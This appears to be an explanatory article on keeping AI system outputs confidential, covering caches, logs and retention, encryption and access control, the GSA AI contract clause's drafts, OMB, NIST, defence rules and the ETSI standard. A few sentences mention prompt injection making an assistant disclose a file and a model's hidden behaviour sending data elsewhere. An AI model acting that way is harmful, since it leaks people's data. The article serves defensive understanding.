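# Protecting AI model outputs from unauthorised access, and the government standards that require it

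## What an AI output is and who might read it without permission

Protecting AI outputs is a branch of information security that deals with who can read what an AI system produces. An output is anything the system generates in response to an input, including text, images, computer code, summaries, and actions such as sending an email. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, describes an AI system in terms of its outputs, as an engineered system that generates "content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set.

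An AI output needs protection because it can contain sensitive information from its inputs. A summary of a personnel file, for example, can include personal details from that file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) therefore advises organisations to handle AI-generated content according to its own sensitivity and that of its inputs. Records of AI use can also reveal sensitive information. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, has written a contract clause that defines "government usage context". According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the term covers information that exists because the government used AI and that reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its nonpublic activities.

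Outputs differ from model artefacts, the files and records that belong to a model or its operation. The most valuable artefacts are usually the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights and the matching software can run the model. Other artefacts include checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model), caches and logs. Caches and logs are harder to classify because they can contain outputs or traces of them. An early draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), counted logs and metadata among its "Data Outputs" for government customers.

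### One answer, from prompt to deletion

In a fictional example, a contractor runs an AI assistant for a government agency with 10,000 staff. The assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, an average of ten per employee, and draws them from the agency's internal files. The contractor sends each request to a company that hosts the model for many customers. Real US agencies also buy AI from outside companies. Jamison (2026), in *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*, reported a 27-month agreement that gives them cheaper access to the models behind ChatGPT.

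An employee signs in and asks which suppliers missed their delivery dates last quarter. The assistant's software searches the agency's files, picks out passages that look relevant and adds them to the question, a step engineers call retrieval. It also adds the system prompt and any earlier turns of the conversation, then sends everything to the model as one prompt. So before the model produces any output, there are already copies of parts of the files outside the folders whose permissions restricted access to them.

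Running a trained model to produce an output is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Kaynar (2025), in *KV Cache Storage Offloading*, illustrates inference with the question "Is tomato a fruit?" In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt and builds a key-value cache, a store of intermediate results. In the decode phase, it generates the answer one token at a time, first "Yes," then "it", then "is." At each step, it takes the results for earlier tokens from the cache and computes only what the new token needs.

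The cache can be kept after the answer is finished because, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, the model can reuse the saved results when a later request begins with exactly the same text. The next turn of a conversation normally begins with the earlier turns, so the reusable part includes the assistant's own answers. The cache stores arrays of numbers rather than the tokens themselves, but those numbers derive from the text, so an operator has good reason to guard them as closely as the text. Lockwood notes in *KV cache* that a live conversation's cache must be in the graphics processor's fast memory while the model generates the next token, whereas idle caches can move to the server's main memory, a local drive or remote storage. Data on a drive, unlike data in memory, remains when the power goes off.

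The answer then travels back through the model company's servers, the contractor's servers and the agency's network to the employee's screen. Encryption hides the words in transit, but the size and timing of the messages can still leak information, which engineers call a side channel. By now the answer may exist in eight places. The periods below come from Microsoft's *Prompt caching*, which covers OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and from OpenAI's description of its business products. Those products include its application programming interface (API), through which a contractor's software would call the model.

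| Where a copy remains | What it contains | When it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache in memory | Intermediate results from the prompt and earlier answers | Microsoft: usually after 5 to 10 idle minutes, always within an hour of last use |
| Prompt cache on a local drive | The same results, moved out of full memory | Microsoft: after 24 hours at most, under extended retention |
| Employee's device | The text on screen, and any download, screenshot or pasted copy | When the employee removes it |
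| Chat history | Questions and answers in readable form | OpenAI: administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise set the period; deleted chats go within 30 days |
| Model company's logs | Inputs and outputs | OpenAI: after 30 days for API traffic |
| Contractor's logs | Whatever the contractor chose to record | On the contractor's schedule, or the contract's |
| Backups | Snapshots of the stores above | When the backup expires, often later than the original |
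| Shared link | A readable page for anyone the link admits | When its owner withdraws it |

With a 30-day retention period, the model company's logs would hold about three million of the hypothetical agency's answers at any moment. Deleting a chat removes it from the employee's history but not from the contractor's logs, the backups or a colleague's screenshot. OpenAI's 30-day period also has an exception for content that the law requires it to keep.

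Some customers can arrange for the provider to keep less data. Under OpenAI's Zero Data Retention setting, the company leaves customer content out of the logs it keeps to detect misuse and ignores any request to store a response. According to OpenAI's data documentation, some API functions may still store "application state", the data a feature needs to continue from one request to the next. A buyer therefore needs to check each function its assistant uses to know whether data is stored.

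### Encryption, permissions and logs

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption in transit protects data as it moves between two machines. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* specifies TLS 1.2 or higher, and TLS is the protocol that also secures ordinary websites. The protection stops at each machine that decrypts the data, so the contractor's server in the invented case handles every answer as plain text.

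Encryption at rest protects stored data, and OpenAI specifies AES-256 for this, a standard cipher with a 256-bit key. It prevents someone who steals a drive or buys a discarded one from reading the data, but does little against someone who gets into the running service, because the service has to decrypt the data to use it. OpenAI also lets customers control their own keys, so they can cut off access later, but the service still needs the key while it processes their data.

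A third kind of protection, encryption in use, is harder to provide because ordinary processors compute on unscrambled data. Confidential computing provides it with hardware-protected memory designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also mentions homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data that stays scrambled, and warns that the strong guarantees some very sensitive applications need "can be difficult or expensive to apply". Buyers should ask what a vendor means by "in use", because an OpenAI help article about data-loss-prevention tools, which look for sensitive information leaving an organisation, uses the phrase for actions on a user's device, not for encrypted memory.

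Authentication establishes who someone is, such as by a password or hardware key, while authorisation determines what that person may see. A login page can confirm that a user is a payroll clerk without deciding whether payroll clerks may read disciplinary files. An AI assistant makes unauthorised access more likely because it opens files on the clerk's behalf, often through its own account. If that account can open every file, the clerk can learn what is in the disciplinary files by asking the assistant, even if the clerk is barred from opening them directly.

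The usual remedy is least privilege, the principle that each user gets only the access a task requires. *Least privilege*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), extends the principle to "processes acting on behalf of users", such as an AI assistant. ETSI likewise tells developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and to assess the risk of each.

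Access logging records who opened what, and when. It doesn't directly stop anyone, but without it an investigator cannot tell whose answers an intruder read. A log that contains the full text of every answer is also one more copy to steal, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to treat logs as sensitive data. An operator can reduce the exposure by recording each answer's identifier instead of its text, but this leaves investigators with less information after an incident.

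### Four kinds of unauthorised reader

An unauthorised reader may steal an AI output or see it by accident, such as when an answer appears on the wrong person's screen. In an early draft, GSA told contractors to guard against "external and internal threat actors, third parties" and disclosure through human or machine error. The choice of safeguard depends mostly on where the reader is in relation to the service.

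An outsider, someone with no account, may tap a network, steal a drive, guess a password or come across a shared link. Encryption and a strong login are most useful against outsiders, and they work well. They are weakest against a stolen password, which makes the outsider look like an employee. The damage then depends on what the account can open. In the invented agency, an average employee's chat history from the past 30 days would hold about 300 answers, while an administrator's access to the logs could expose all three million.

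Another tenant is a different customer whose work runs on the same service or hardware. This customer has logged in properly over an encrypted connection, so login checks and encryption do not protect the agency's answer if a software fault puts it in the wrong session. Separating customers' data helps. GSA's draft required contractors to keep government data logically separate from other customers' data. Microsoft does not share prompt caches between Azure subscriptions, but a contractor that served two agencies through one subscription would need a further barrier between them.

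Encryption does not keep out all of the provider's own staff. In the invented case, they include employees of both the contractor and the model company, and some of them hold the keys or administer the machines that do. Strictly limiting each employee's access reduces the number who can read outputs, and short retention leaves them less to read. GSA's draft called for "eyes off" handling, under which people could look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and every look had to be logged, justified and visible to the government. The final clause, Will reports, lets hosting, support, security and maintenance firms reach government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Both versions are promises about conduct. Confidential computing adds a technical barrier while the machine is processing data, but it does not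 protect a readable log that the same staff can open.

An account holder who takes more than the terms allow is the hardest case for the usual tools, because the system is supposed to deliver answers to this person. Encryption and confidential computing protect the answers only until they reach the screen. The account holder might be a clerk looking for files outside the job, or a customer collecting answers in bulk to train a rival model, known as distillation. Per-file permissions work against the clerk. For bulk collection, ETSI gives limits on the rate of access to a model as an example of a suitable control. These limits have to apply to individual accounts, because one that drew 2,000 answers in a day would take 200 times the invented agency's average but make up only 2 per cent of its traffic.

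No single safeguard stops all four, because each one depends on trusting somebody, such as whoever holds the encryption key or whoever can log in. Safeguards can also conflict. Quick deletion leaves less for a dishonest administrator to read, but it can also destroy the evidence of what that administrator did. GSA's draft partly addressed this by requiring contractors to preserve relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. That helps only if someone notices the incident before routine deletion erases the logs.

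### Laws, contracts, standards and guidance

Four kinds of document set out what an operator should do about these readers, and they differ in whom they bind. A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and courts or regulators can enforce it. It can also override a privacy promise. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* states that the law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers with zero retention.

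A contract clause binds the parties that accept it, and the usual penalties for breaking it are commercial, such as losing the contract. The GSA clause bound nobody while it was a draft. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) opened a revised draft for comment from 17 June to 3 August. GSA then issued the final version as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulation that, as Will explains, serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. An October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, gives 19 October as the effective date and notes that the clause overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service. The clause applies only if it is in the contract, so if the invented agency had signed its deal a year earlier, the contractor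 would owe nothing under the clause until a contract change added it.

A voluntary standard sets out requirements that an organisation can choose to meet and an assessor can check. In ETSI's document, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but even a "shall" applies only to those who claim to follow the standard or who must follow it under a contract or national law. For example, system operators "shall" log system and user actions but "should" analyse those logs for anomalies and security breaches, so an operator could meet the logging requirement without anyone reading the logs. ETSI also set 30 September 2026 as the date for withdrawing conflicting national standards, a deadline that applies to national standards bodies, not to companies that run AI systems.

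Guidance is advice, with no formal test of compliance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre writes its recommendations as descriptions of a careful organisation ("You treat logs as sensitive data"), and an operator that ignores them breaks no rule. An agency can make a recommendation binding on a contractor by copying it into the contract.

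## Which United States rules cover AI outputs

A few US federal rules name AI outputs in their text. The clearest example is the GSA clause, numbered 552.239-7001 in the agency's acquisition regulation. It protects only government customers, so a hospital that buys the same assistant from the same contractor gets no rights under it. Most federal rules that cover outputs do so because outputs are information. These rules protect certain kinds of information, or information on certain kinds of systems, regardless of what produced it. State laws on frontier models deal mainly with developers' safety practices and do little to protect the answers a customer receives.

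### What counts as an output under the GSA clause

GSA published drafts in March and June 2026 before it issued the final text. The March draft protected two kinds of data. "Data Inputs" were whatever the government, or someone acting for it, submitted to the system, from a prompt to a knowledge base. "Data Outputs" were what the system generated in performing the contract, including responses, results, analyses, anonymised and derivative data, metadata, logs, synthetic data and "any other output or action produced by ...". Corrections and annotations to the inputs also counted as outputs. Inputs and outputs together made up "Government Data", all of which the government owned.

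The definition is broad. It includes anonymised data, for example, so a contractor that removes the names from an answer still has the same duties.

The draft made one exception, for technical system-level data such as performance metrics, token counts and processing times, which a contractor needs to send bills and keep the service running. The exception applied only if the data contained no government data and no "government usage context". Even a count of answers can reveal what an agency is doing. Suppose the invented agency has an office of 50 people who investigate suppliers. At the agency's average of ten answers per employee a day, the office receives about 500 answers a day. If the daily count jumps to 5,000, anyone who can see the count may guess that an investigation has begun, even without reading the answers.

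The March draft used the phrase "government usage context" without defining it. The final definition depends on whether information reveals how the government works. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that it uses nearly the same criteria as a test that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposed at a GSA listening session in July. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the definition covers both single records and several taken "in the aggregate", as well as inferences about the government's "workloads, priorities, or methods".

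The investigators' daily counts would probably meet that definition, but a single monthly total for all of the contractor's customers probably would not. The definition covers records in combination, so a contractor has to consider what a reader could learn from its telemetry as a whole, rather than approve each field separately. Tillipman told Will that the wording helps clarify the line between protecting sensitive information and letting vendors keep their products working, but that "a lot of work" remains.

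The final clause also excludes "underlying Background Data and third-party proprietary data" from the definition of outputs. Background Data is a contractor's own material, such as reference works or a knowledge base, that predates the contract or that the contractor developed independently of it. If the assistant quotes the contractor's product manual, the manual still belongs to the contractor, but the answer as a whole shows what the agency was asking about. Protecting the whole answer would be easier and safer than trying to separate the contractor's passages from the government's in every answer.

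### What a contractor has to do with them

The March draft spelled out the duties at length. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compared it with the June version in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* and found that the core had not changed: government ownership, limits on human access, separation from other customers' data, a ban on training, and deletion when the contract ends. Neither draft binds anyone now. GSA published the operative text in memo RGO-2026-01, where contractors should check the exact wording of each duty.

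The March draft's general duty was for contractors to use "reasonable" technical, administrative, physical and organisational safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or unlawful access. It specified no cipher or deadline, so a contractor and an agency could disagree in good faith about what was reasonable. The more specific duties left less room for disagreement. Besides the "eyes off" limits on human access, the draft required several layers of defence to keep government data separate from other customers' data, through access controls, labels, encryption or policy enforcement points. It also required continuous monitoring, and contractors had to give the government tools for keeping its own detailed records of how the system processed its data.

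The draft confined government data to the "agreed-upon premises or authorized services" unless the ordering agency consented otherwise in writing, but it did not restrict the data to any particular country. The limit applied to access as well as storage, so a support engineer who opened the agency's logs from an unapproved service would have broken it even if no copy of the logs had moved.

The training ban covered any use of government data to train, fine-tune or otherwise improve an AI model, including a model run by a third party. The draft also barred the contractor from using government data to guide its advertising, sales, strategy or other business decisions, so a product manager could not use the agency's questions to decide what to sell next. The contractor could use feedback containing government data only to perform the contract. This would include a comment in which an employee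 marked an answer as wrong and pasted in part of it.

Deletion is likely to be the hardest duty to carry out. At the end of the contract, the contractor had to delete government data from all of its systems, along with "all copies, backups and derivatives thereof", and certify the deletion in writing. In the invented case, many of those copies are on the model company's machines, which the contractor cannot inspect. The contractor would have to rely on the model company for evidence that they had been deleted, so it needs to get the company's agreement to supply that evidence before it signs with the agency.

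Some of the draft's other requirements created new copies to protect. To let officials trace how the system reached an answer, GSA asked for summaries of the intermediate steps and, where the system had retrieved documents, links to the sources and "relevant excerpts" from them. This audit trail can contain passages from files with restricted access, so it needs permissions at least as strict as those on the files. The draft also required tools that let the agency export its whole conversational history and its uploaded documents in a machine-readable format, and these tools need equally strict permissions.

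The March draft also allowed exceptions to much of this. The handling duties applied "unless otherwise expressly stated by the ordering agency", and the agency and vendor could revise the paragraphs on data, privacy and portability when the agency placed an order. The June draft dropped the provision for revising an order by mutual agreement, as Pullin and colleagues note, and required the contracting officer's written authorisation for any adjustment. This gives vendors less flexibility, but it at least means that a named official has to approve any weaker protection in writing.

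### How the clause changed between March and October

GSA changed the clause's scope more than its core duties. For example, GSA added an exemption for everyday office software in June but had largely removed it by the final version.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A contractor provides or uses AI in performing a GSA contract | A large language model processes government data | The government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes in or comes out |
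| AI inside office software | No exemption | Exempt in common commercial products such as word processors | Covers document and productivity tools that use a language model |
| Contractor's internal AI tools | Covered when used for the contract | Possibly covered if government data passes through them | Generally outside the clause |
| Suppliers | The prime contractor answers for every AI service provider | Four roles, each with its own supplementary clause | Subcontractors that handle government data |

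The second row matters a great deal because much government writing happens in a word processor or an email program. Under the June draft, the clause would have protected a summary of a personnel file that an agency made in a dedicated chatbot, but it might not have protected an equally sensitive summary made with a button in the agency's word processor. The final clause mostly removes that difference, although the parties can still argue about whether the model is a "material feature" of a particular product.

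The third row is the opposite case. Suppose a consulting firm holds a GSA contract to write a report, and one of its staff pastes an agency's unpublished figures into the firm's own AI tool. Pullin and colleagues warned in July that the June draft might apply to that firm even though the contract was not for AI services. Will reports that the final clause does not cover a contractor's internal use unless the government receives or uses the tool, or the contracting officer specifies otherwise. The firm may still have duties under other rules on contract information. But an agency that wants the AI-specific duties, such as the ban on training, would do well to ask its contracting officer to include them.

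Vendors had objected most immediately to the licence in the March draft, which would have let the government use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. A company whose model declines certain requests on safety grounds would have had to choose between its policy and its contract. The June draft removed both provisions and tied the licence to the purposes and scope of the contract. This was a large concession, though it had little to do with confidentiality because it concerned what the government could make a model produce. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the change among several protections that contractors gained in June.

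The June draft also protected contractors by excusing them from handing over trade secrets as part of their documentation. A vendor has a fair reason to want this, because details of how it isolates customers might help a competitor or an attacker. But an agency that has to judge whether outputs are safe may then have to accept a summary of the safeguards when it would prefer to see the design.

### The argument over suppliers

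Often one company trains an AI model, a second hosts it, and a third builds the application that the agency buys. The June draft sorted these companies into four roles (developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider) and included a supplementary clause for each. The prime contractor, the company that signs with the government, would have to pass the right clause to each company, which procurement lawyers call flowdown. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, pointed out that flowdown would reach companies that might not be party to the main contract. Pullin and colleagues added that some of these companies might not know they were supporting federal work.

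The difficulty was greatest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. These developers may have no contract with their users and no way of knowing who they are. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, welcomed some of the June revisions but called the flowdown duties unworkable for these developers (PSC, 2026). It also asked for a phased timetable and narrower government ownership of data and intellectual property. Nvidia, whose chips run many AI systems, wrote in comments quoted by Will, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

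GSA largely adopted that principle. The final clause drops the four roles, and its flowdown duties apply to a subcontractor only if it handles government data. This is the better test for confidentiality. A developer that publishes its weights and never sees the agency's questions has no answers to leak, but a company hosting those weights may hold three million of them. The test works less well against a flaw in the model itself, such as a hidden behaviour that sends data elsewhere, because the developer who could have caused the flaw may have no obligations to the government. Rules on a supplier's origin and on foreign control partly cover that risk. The prime contractor need not pass those rules down for a fully open model, meaning one whose code and training data are public as well as its weights. The exception does not cover models for which only the weights are public.

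The prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. It must use "best efforts" in its due diligence when choosing and overseeing subcontractors, and it demonstrates compliance through the terms it passes down to them, their attestations and its own records of that diligence. It must also tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation. Most of this evidence consists of documents in which one company vouches for another. These documents help an agency assign blame after a leak, but to find out whether one customer can see another's answers, the agency has to ask for a test. The clause helps with this by requiring the contractor to supply guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the agency configures the model.

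Much of the public dispute concerned the "unbiased AI principles", which the drafts took from an executive order on ideological bias in models. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, names these principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI among the main complaints from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. The government cut the list of principles from the final clause, which calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, but kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that people could understand that phrase very differently. These provisions do not govern who may read a model's outputs, but the dispute over them took up attention that the data-handling duties might otherwise have received.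 Those duties came through the first round of comments with little change.

Reactions to the final terms were mixed but warmer than before. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Will that the terms were a stronger foundation for protecting government data in AI systems. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but said several areas could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. Palantir, which had asked GSA to withdraw the rule, did not comment.

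### Which contracts the clause reaches

Will reports that contracting officers could use the clause in new contracts as soon as it was released, before it became mandatory, and may add it to existing contracts at their discretion. The first thing for a contractor to check is therefore the list of clauses in its contract, including any recent modification.

According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the June draft was intended for GSA's government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, which many agencies use to order commercial products at prices agreed in advance. GSA planned to add the final clause to that schedule through an update called Refresh 34, set for 6 November 2026. A single update can reach far more vendors than negotiating contract by contract. A formal rulemaking with another public comment period is still to come, and the terms could change again.

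An agency's power to depart from its own regulation also has limits. In a memo on its procurement overhaul, GSA (2026) explained that its class deviations could add new language to align with the government-wide overhaul or with the requirements of an executive order or a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, had already issued a memorandum about buying AI.

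### OMB's limit on training

Memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (April 2025), directs agencies to include a term in their AI contracts that permanently prohibits vendors from using non-public agency inputs or "outputted results" to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. It is one of the few federal instructions that protect outputs by name.

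Training can compromise confidentiality because a model can memorise parts of its training text and later reproduce them for someone else. An answer that summarises a disciplinary file could in principle resurface this way long after the vendor had deleted the original, because deleting training data does not remove what the model has learned from it. This is a good reason to make the prohibition on training permanent and to settle it before the first prompt.

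The memorandum is narrower than the GSA clause. Its training limit stops a vendor from using an agency's answers to train a commercial model, but does not stop the vendor's employees from reading them. GSA's March draft restricted both. The memorandum also binds only agencies, which are left to bind their vendors, so if an agency omits the term, a vendor that trains on the data has not broken the memorandum. It covers new solicitations from October 2025, with exceptions for national security systems and for common commercial products that merely have AI built in. The second exception resembles one that GSA tried in June and then narrowed.

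### Security controls that never mention AI

Federal law required agencies to protect their information and the systems that hold it long before they bought chatbots. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 extends that duty to systems that a contractor runs for an agency. Agencies meet it largely by choosing safeguards from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. A mandatory federal standard requires agencies to apply these controls to their systems, except national security systems, at a level that matches the harm a breach could do, although the catalogue itself is issued as general guidance.

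The controls apply to information however it was produced. A model's answer gets the same protection as a spreadsheet typed by a clerk, as long as the agency has included the AI service within the boundary of the system it assesses. Several controls are particularly relevant to leftover copies of an answer.

| Control in SP 800-53 | Subject | Where it bears on an AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3 | Enforcing access permissions | Which files the assistant may open for a user, and which chats the user may read |
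| AC-6 | Least privilege | How much the assistant's own account can reach |
| SC-4 | Information left in shared resources | Whether one customer's data remains in memory that another customer then uses |
| SC-8 | Protecting transmissions | The answer on its way to the screen |
| SC-28 | Protecting stored information | Chat histories, saved caches and backups |
| AU-9 | Protecting audit records | Logs that contain prompts or answers |

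The control SI-15, "Information Output Filtering", is meant to check that a program's output matches what its operators expect. Despite its title, it does not govern who receives an AI output, so an assistant could pass the check and still show a correct answer to someone who isn't authorised to see it.

The catalogue is general, so it does not go out of date when a new kind of model arrives. But its generality is also its main weakness, because an assessor who has never heard of a key-value cache may not think to test one against SC-4, even though the rule covers it.

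FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, applies these controls to cloud services. One assessment of a service can support its use by many agencies, but the authorisation covers only a defined service. A model company's authorised service may not include its newest feature, and a contractor's application may send prompts to a second service that nobody has assessed. An agency using a hosted model should therefore trace the path of an answer through every service involved and check that the authorisation covers each one.

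NIST has been adapting the catalogue to AI through a set of overlays, each of which selects and adjusts the controls that matter for one kind of system. It set out the project in August 2025 as *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, proposing separate overlays for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers. In October 2026 it renamed the project after an order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", so a search under the old title may miss newer material. An overlay does not bind a contractor on its own, but it could show an assessor who knows the general controls well where to look in an AI system.

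### The defence rules

Section 1512 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set, within 180 days, a department-wide policy for the cybersecurity and governance of AI and machine-learning systems and their models. The policy must address a list of threats that includes data leakage, prompt injection and model extraction. Section 1512 covers outputs by implication, because all three threats can work through a model's answers. An answer may reveal too much, an injected instruction can make an assistant disclose a file, and an attacker can collect a model's replies in order to copy it.

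Section 1513 directs the department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The covered technology includes source code, model weights, and the methods, data and software used to develop the system. The emphasis is on stopping an adversary from stealing or tampering with these components. The framework protects the answers a finished system gives to a soldier or an analyst only indirectly, to the extent that the same safeguards secure the machines that produce them. The department must build on NIST's publications and its own existing programmes, and impose the resulting requirements on contractors through its acquisition rules.

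Those acquisition rules have been changing. A Pentagon memo, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), instructs contracting officers to use a revised part on information and supply-chain security "in lieu of the text codified" in the Code of Federal Regulations, and attaches a revised defence supplement on the same subjects. A contractor that relies on the published code may therefore be using text that no longer governs new contracts. The reliable source is the clause in the contract, read together with the current deviation.

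The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the existing programme most likely to affect a defence contractor's AI tools. It checks whether contractors protect federal contract information and controlled unclassified information on their own systems. Federal contract information includes non-public information that a contractor receives from the government or generates for it under a contract. Controlled unclassified information has its own handling and marking rules. Contractors must meet 15 basic safeguards at Level 1 and the 110 requirements of NIST Special Publication 800-171 at Level 2.

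That scheme applies whether or not AI is involved, and the words "generated for" the government fit an AI output well. If an engineer uses a chatbot to draft a test report for the Pentagon, the draft is likely to be contract information as soon as it is generated. The contractor's assessment should then cover the tool that produced the draft and the places where it is stored. In this respect CMMC is broader than the final GSA clause, which mostly does not cover a contractor's internal tools. CMMC applies in phases, so its requirements differ between defence contractors, and a bidder has to check which level, if any, the solicitation names.

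### The rules compared

In the table, "named" means the rule explicitly mentions outputs or results, and "implied" means it covers them as information or as part of a system.

| Rule | Legal force | Who is bound | AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause 552.239-7001, final text | Binding contract term | Contractors whose contracts contain it, and subcontractors through flowdown | Named |
| March and June drafts of the clause | None; superseded | Nobody | Named |
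| OMB memorandum M-25-22 | Binding instruction within the executive branch | Agencies, which must then bind vendors by contract | Named, for training |
| Federal Information Security Modernization Act | Statute | Agencies, including for systems that contractors run on their behalf | Implied |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Catalogue that a mandatory federal standard applies to agency systems | Agencies, and contractors through their contracts | Implied |
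| FedRAMP | Federal programme with a basis in statute | Agencies, and cloud providers that seek authorisation | Implied |
| NIST's AI overlays | Voluntary unless an agency or contract adopts them | Nobody directly | Implied |
| Section 1512 | Statute | The Department of Defense | Implied, through threats such as data leakage |
| Section 1513 | Statute | The department first; contractors through acquisition rules | Implied; the section names models, code and data |
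| CMMC | Regulation that takes effect through contracts | Defence contractors whose solicitations name a level | Implied, as information generated for the government |

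## Which European, British, Chinese and other rules cover AI outputs

The main European and British texts on AI security are less direct than the GSA clause, which names outputs and requires contractors to protect them. They mention outputs mostly as something an attacker could tamper with or study to learn about the model. In Europe, data protection law gives the strongest protection against unauthorised readers, but it covers an output only if it contains personal data. A Chinese rule comes closer to covering conversations themselves, but it applies only to services offered to the public.

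### From a British code to a European standard

In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published non-binding joint guidelines on developing AI systems securely. The guidelines warn that an attacker can reconstruct a model, or its training data, by stealing the model's weights or by querying it through an ordinary service. They therefore recommend controls on the query interface to detect and stop attempts to extract confidential information.

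The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) built on these guidelines, which 19 international partners had endorsed. The Code is voluntary and has 13 principles, ranging from staff training to the disposal of old models. When the government published it, it said it would submit the text to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. In a 2024 consultation, 80 per cent of respondents supported the plan.

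ETSI published its version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It took the text through the approval procedure for European Standards between September and December, then published it as EN 304 223. The new status meant that national standards bodies had to publish or endorse the text as a national standard by 30 September 2026. The content barely changed. The provisions most relevant to outputs are almost word for word those of the British Code, so an organisation that follows one needs to do little more to follow the other.

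The Code's glossary defines an "inference attack" as one in which someone analyses a model's outputs to retrieve sensitive information about the training data "or users". ETSI's list of terms omits this definition and keeps only "model inversion", which concerns training data. The omission has little practical effect because none of the Code's provisions relied on the definition, but the definition was one of the few places where either text covered the risk that outputs could reveal information about users.

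The Code uses "shall" and "should" as ETSI's text does, and its requirements also apply only to organisations that adopt it. ETSI's text did not become law when it became a European Standard, because EU legislation defines standards as voluntary specifications (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*).

A law can still give a standard legal effect. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, provided the European Commission has accepted the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard under the Act so far, on quality management. EN 304 223 therefore doesn't give companies this presumption.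 A vendor that cites it has described its security practices but has not shown that it complies with the AI Act.

### What the ETSI standard requires for outputs

Provision 5.2.1-4 is the closest the standard comes to a duty to keep answers confidential. It requires developers, system operators, data custodians (those who control permissions on the data) and end-users to protect "sensitive data, such as training or test data", against unauthorised access. Training and test data are only examples, so a sensitive answer should also qualify. But both examples come from model development, and an assessor guided by them might check the training files and overlook the chat history.

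The provision then refers readers to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data, but that clause is about the supply chain and has none. The drafters may have meant clause 5.2.2, on infrastructure, which covers access to data. The table lists the provisions most directly relevant to outputs.

| Provision | Force | Who must act, and how | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1-4 | Shall | All four groups protect sensitive data against unauthorised access | Whether answers count as sensitive data |
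| 5.2.2-1 | Shall | Developers and operators evaluate access controls and identify measures to secure APIs, models, data and pipelines | Which measures to choose |
| 5.2.2-2 | Shall | Developers that offer an API to outsiders apply controls against attacks through it | How strict a rate limit to set |
| 5.2.5-4 | Should | Developers check that outputs do not let operators or users reverse engineer the model or its training data | Leaks of one customer's data to another |
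| 5.4.2-1 | Shall | Operators log system and user actions | Who may read the logs |
| 5.5.1-2 | Shall | Developers and operators securely delete "applicable data" when they decommission a model or system | How long to keep answers while the system runs |

Several of the requirements are weaker than the word "shall" suggests. Read literally, provision 5.2.2-1 requires an operator to evaluate its access controls and identify suitable measures, but not to implement those measures. Another provision partly fills this gap by requiring operators to apply controls to the risks they have identified, but it lets them weigh the cost of a control and their own tolerance for risk. Two operators with the same assistant could therefore protect its answers very differently and both claim to follow the standard.

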